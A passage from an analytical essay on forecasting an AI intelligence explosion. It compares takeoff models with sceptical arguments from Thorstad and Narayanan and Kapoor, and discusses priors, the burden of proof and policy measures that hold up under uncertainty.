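The reviewer expected reality to differ substantially from Davidson's forecast, but still thought the project had "a lot of value" because it gave people something definite to criticise and later compare with events. Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the same historical comparison in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), but draw a more restrictive lesson. They write that at the start of the industrial revolution it would have been useful to imagine an industrial world, but futile to try to predict electricity or computers. They therefore describe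 a world with AI far more advanced than today's and do not try to look further ahead.

### Which forecasts report their authors' priors

Weak data and untested equations make some conclusions depend on the prior, but not necessarily every conclusion drawn from the same model. A good test is whether new facts would change the conclusion. The AI 2027 timelines model did badly because its accelerating curve reached infinity after the same amount of time regardless of what AI could do at the start. Davidson's older model did better, since newer figures for computing power and algorithms brought its date for human-level AI forward by about a decade. Its forecast still depended on its equations, but not only on what Davidson already believed.

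| Conclusion | Range of answers | Does it depend on the prior? |
|---|---|---|
| AI progress will become infinite | Yes under a power law with no delays, never if each round has a minimum length | Yes, on the choice of equation |
| A software intelligence explosion is more likely than not | 37% to 60% of Tadepalli's draws, depending on the weight given to each source | Yes |
| An intelligence explosion before 2029 is more likely than not | Erdil about 20%, Kokotajlo more than 50% | Yes |
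| An intelligence explosion before 2029 has at least a 10% chance | The same | Not between these two |
| Anthropic's models are improving faster than before October 2025 | 1.1 to 2.9 times the old pace | Hardly |

The fourth row would change if the comparison included an informed critic who gave the explosion a 1% chance. The disagreement is therefore partly about who counts as informed, which can't be resolved by modeling.

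Forecasters can also defend models whose results do depend on priors, because an explicit model can show where people disagree. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, could trace most of their disagreement with Davidson and Houlden to how much new abilities add to r. Without a model, people arguing over whether takeoff will be "fast" might never have found that out. But this doesn't always work. Greenblatt could not tell which inputs made the GATE model so much less aggressive than his own expectations.

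If the evidence cannot narrow r further than 0.4 to 3.6, it does not justify near-certainty that self-sustaining acceleration will happen, or that it won't. Thorstad writes that the falsity of the singularity hypothesis should be uncontroversial. That may be reasonable for the extreme hypothesis he has in mind, but a range this wide would not justify the same confidence in ruling out a few years of progress in one year. Critics can fairly reply that a wide range only restates ignorance, but restating it is useful when people on both sides have been speaking as if they knew.

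### Where the burden of proof lies

Even if a forecast mostly reflects its author's priors, a reader who ignores it for that reason is left with whatever they believed before. To conclude that AI will develop gradually, they need the further premise that gradual change is the right default expectation.

Thorstad argues that sustained explosive growth is an extraordinary claim, meaning one with a low prior probability, so its advocates owe extraordinary evidence and people should give it low credence until they provide it. By Bayes's rule, someone who starts at 1% needs evidence 99 times as likely if an explosion is coming as if it isn't to reach 50%, while someone who starts at 20% needs evidence only 4 times as likely. The amount of evidence advocates owe therefore depends on how low the prior is, and Thorstad gives no number for it.

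Thorstad gives further reasons for scepticism. Good ideas get harder to find. For example, a billion dollars of research produced more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. A single bottleneck can hold up a whole process, and every process eventually meets physical limits. These are good reasons to doubt that growth would continue through many orders of magnitude. But many takeoff models already include diminishing returns, as he acknowledges.

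Thorstad's last reason is that intelligence grows much more slowly than the computing power behind it. He cites a survey which found that exponential growth in computing power had brought only linear gains in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the modelling of oil reservoirs. Chess and Go were measured by Elo rating, which is logarithmic, so the linear result in those two cases depends on the choice of scale, but this reply does not apply to the other three.

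Thorstad also has a good objection to Chalmers's support for the proportionality thesis. Chalmers argues that Alan Turing was enough of a better designer than an average person to design a computer, where the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that one moment early in the history of computing cannot show that high returns will last. The record of drug and chip research is much longer but has a similar limitation, because people did nearly all of that research.

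The abstract of Thorstad (2022), an earlier version of the paper, called the growth assumptions "implausible". The 2024 abstract calls them "undersupported", which is easier to defend but is not enough to establish the critics' conclusion. A claim can lack support without being improbable, and finding that it lacks support does not change a person's prior. There is also no direct evidence that change will be gradual after AI takes over research.

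Narayanan and Kapoor's case for gradual change rests on a comparison with electricity, computers and the internet. Factories took nearly 40 years after Edison's first power station to get large productivity gains from electricity, because they first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their work. Innovation and adoption also took decades for the other technologies, and *AI as Normal Technology* concludes that "we should expect the same" for AI. The argument is about AI's effects on the world, and Narayanan and Kapoor say it would apply even if progress in AI methods became arbitrarily fast. It is therefore compatible with a company making five years of AI progress internally in one year.

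In a note from September 2026, Narayanan extends the comparison to AI research itself. He was responding to Anthropic's report that AI was completing a rapidly growing share of its research work. At many software companies, AI now writes nearly all the code, yet they still need engineers and release software only moderately faster. Narayanan calls this "our default expectation" for AI research, but adds that the precedent is no guarantee. He expects AI to take over whatever people can specify as a task, leaving them the essential work between tasks that is hard to formalise. He also points out that individual scientists have become more productive while science as a whole has slowed by most measures, and thinks AI may make this worse by leading everyone to similar ideas.

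Google DeepMind's steady trend in October fits Narayanan's expectation better than Anthropic's doubled pace does. But a "default expectation" is a prior, and this one depends on the choice of past cases as much as any forecast of fast takeoff does. Economic growth sped up over the past ten thousand years, so someone who started from that history would have a different default.

Despite this symmetry, the two priors are not equally good. The gradual one has been right many times, since most technologies have taken decades to change the world. The case for fast takeoff has no comparable record and rests on the argument that AI differs from those technologies because it can do the research that improves it. Choosing between the priors requires judging how much that difference matters, and doubts about takeoff models don't help with that judgment.

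The same problem affects default assumptions that don't mention technology. A reader commenting on *The basic argument for AI safety* reasons that any single decade, out of all possible decades, has a very small chance of bringing superintelligence. That estimate is sensible for someone who knows nothing about the decade in question, but it needs revising for a decade when AI writes most of the code at the companies building it.

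### Responsible scepticism

The philosopher Dan Williams shares the sceptics' starting point. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), he writes that crazy things rarely happen and that the largest and fastest transformation in history would be very crazy. But he thinks responsible sceptics should acknowledge how quickly AI is improving and not deny that it can do things it already does. He also thinks they should not confidently predict that current methods are about to stop working, or assume that human abilities depend on something a machine could never reproduce.

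Thorstad and Narayanan largely meet these conditions. Thorstad grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, and Narayanan's argument allows for AI that writes all the code. Williams also requires sceptics to accept that the people who expect superintelligence soon may be right, because he knows of no decisive argument against them. He thinks this possibility should weigh heavily in collective decisions. He adds that the best sceptical arguments concern speed and scale, and leave open the possibility that AI will keep taking over research and getting more capable, but more slowly and unevenly.

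Narayanan and Kapoor say they cannot be certain and that they are describing the median outcome, but they have not tried to put probabilities on the alternatives, so it is hard to tell how far they allow for being wrong. A person could share their median and still give fast takeoff a 1% or a 30% chance. *High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* raises the related question of whether philosophers who dismiss the dangers of AI think the risk is negligible or think people should ignore it even though it isn't. The first view is a claim about the world, which evidence can correct, while the second is a claim about how to make decisions.

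Williams also mentions a case in which a low prior produced a poor forecast. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance of an AI winning Mathematical Olympiad gold, the outcome Christiano and Yudkowsky had bet on. The result is weak evidence about takeoff, but it suggests that assuming "crazy things rarely happen" can lead forecasters to assign probabilities that are too low to AI developments.

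### Acting when priors decide

Chan and colleagues call the evidence for an explosion preliminary and still want governments to prepare urgently. This is consistent, because preparation can be worthwhile at a moderate probability. In the simplest case, a measure does some good if takeoff is fast and some harm if it is gradual, and is worth taking when:

probability of fast takeoff > harm / (harm + good)

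If a measure would do 19 times as much good in a fast takeoff as it would do harm without one, it is worth taking when the probability of a fast takeoff is above 5%. A sceptic who puts that probability at 20% and a believer who puts it at 80% should therefore both support it. If the good and the harm are equal, the threshold is 50% and they will disagree. They will disagree only about measures with thresholds between 20% and 80%.

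Narayanan and Kapoor focus on the harm, arguing that drastic measures designed for uncontrollable superintelligence would make things much worse if AI turns out to be a normal technology. Chan and colleagues warn of a similar danger, that badly designed rules could let a government slow down every company except a favoured one. Another weakness of the formula is that the good and the harm are guesses, so anyone who makes the good large enough can justify almost anything at a tiny probability.

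One response is to report a range instead of a single forecast. A range shows disagreement, but forecasters still have to choose which priors to include, and readers can pick the end they prefer. A very wide range may also be useless for planning, such as Kokotajlo and Lifland's interval for the last step to superintelligence, which extended to a million years of human work.

Another reply is to average over several models. If a forecaster gives equal weight to Davidson and Houlden's 60% chance of three years of progress in one year and to a sceptical model's 5%, the average is about 33%. Averaging gives each model a nonzero probability, so evidence can change the weights. An event twice as likely under the first model as under the second would raise the first model's weight to two-thirds and the average to 42%. But the initial weights are also priors. If the first model started with a quarter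 of the weight instead of half, the initial average would be 19%.

The average can also be a poor basis for planning. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and that of AI 2027. A plan for a moderate-speed takeoff could be too slow if superintelligence arrives within a year and unnecessary if change takes decades.

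The remaining option is to look for actions that do reasonably well under several priors. Some of these already have support from both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor make reducing uncertainty a main goal of policy, and Chan and colleagues' first priority is to find out how much of their research AI companies have automated. Narayanan considers regulating fully closed-loop self-improvement more important and practical than limiting computing power. People can agree that companies should not remove humans from AI research without safeguards, whether or not they expect an explosion to follow. Smith (2026), in *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, has come to doubt that the AI safety debate should centre on explosions at all.

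Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, which means improving society's ability to absorb many kinds of shocks. In their guide they contrast it with "the false comfort of prediction". Chan and colleagues propose some such measures, including emergency plans and better medical defences against biological attack. But resilience takes time and money. In *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention* (2026), Narayanan and Kapoor say governments have been reluctant to invest in it, partly because restricting AI companies is easier to justify than measures that affect society at large.

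Measures that make sense under every prior tend to be mild, and a fast takeoff might need stronger ones. Chan and colleagues want governments to prepare stronger measures in advance, such as ways to pause particular research workloads in data centres, and activate them as evidence emerges. Thorstad gives a reason to wait if powerful AI is far off, since later generations will know more and have more money, and may find today's safety research irrelevant to their technology. Waiting is much riskier if takeoff is near and fast, because a government that waits for clear evidence of acceleration may have only months left to do work that takes years. For example, AI could speed up the design of a virus and a vaccine equally, but the virus spreads by itself while people have to manufacture the vaccine and give it to each patient.
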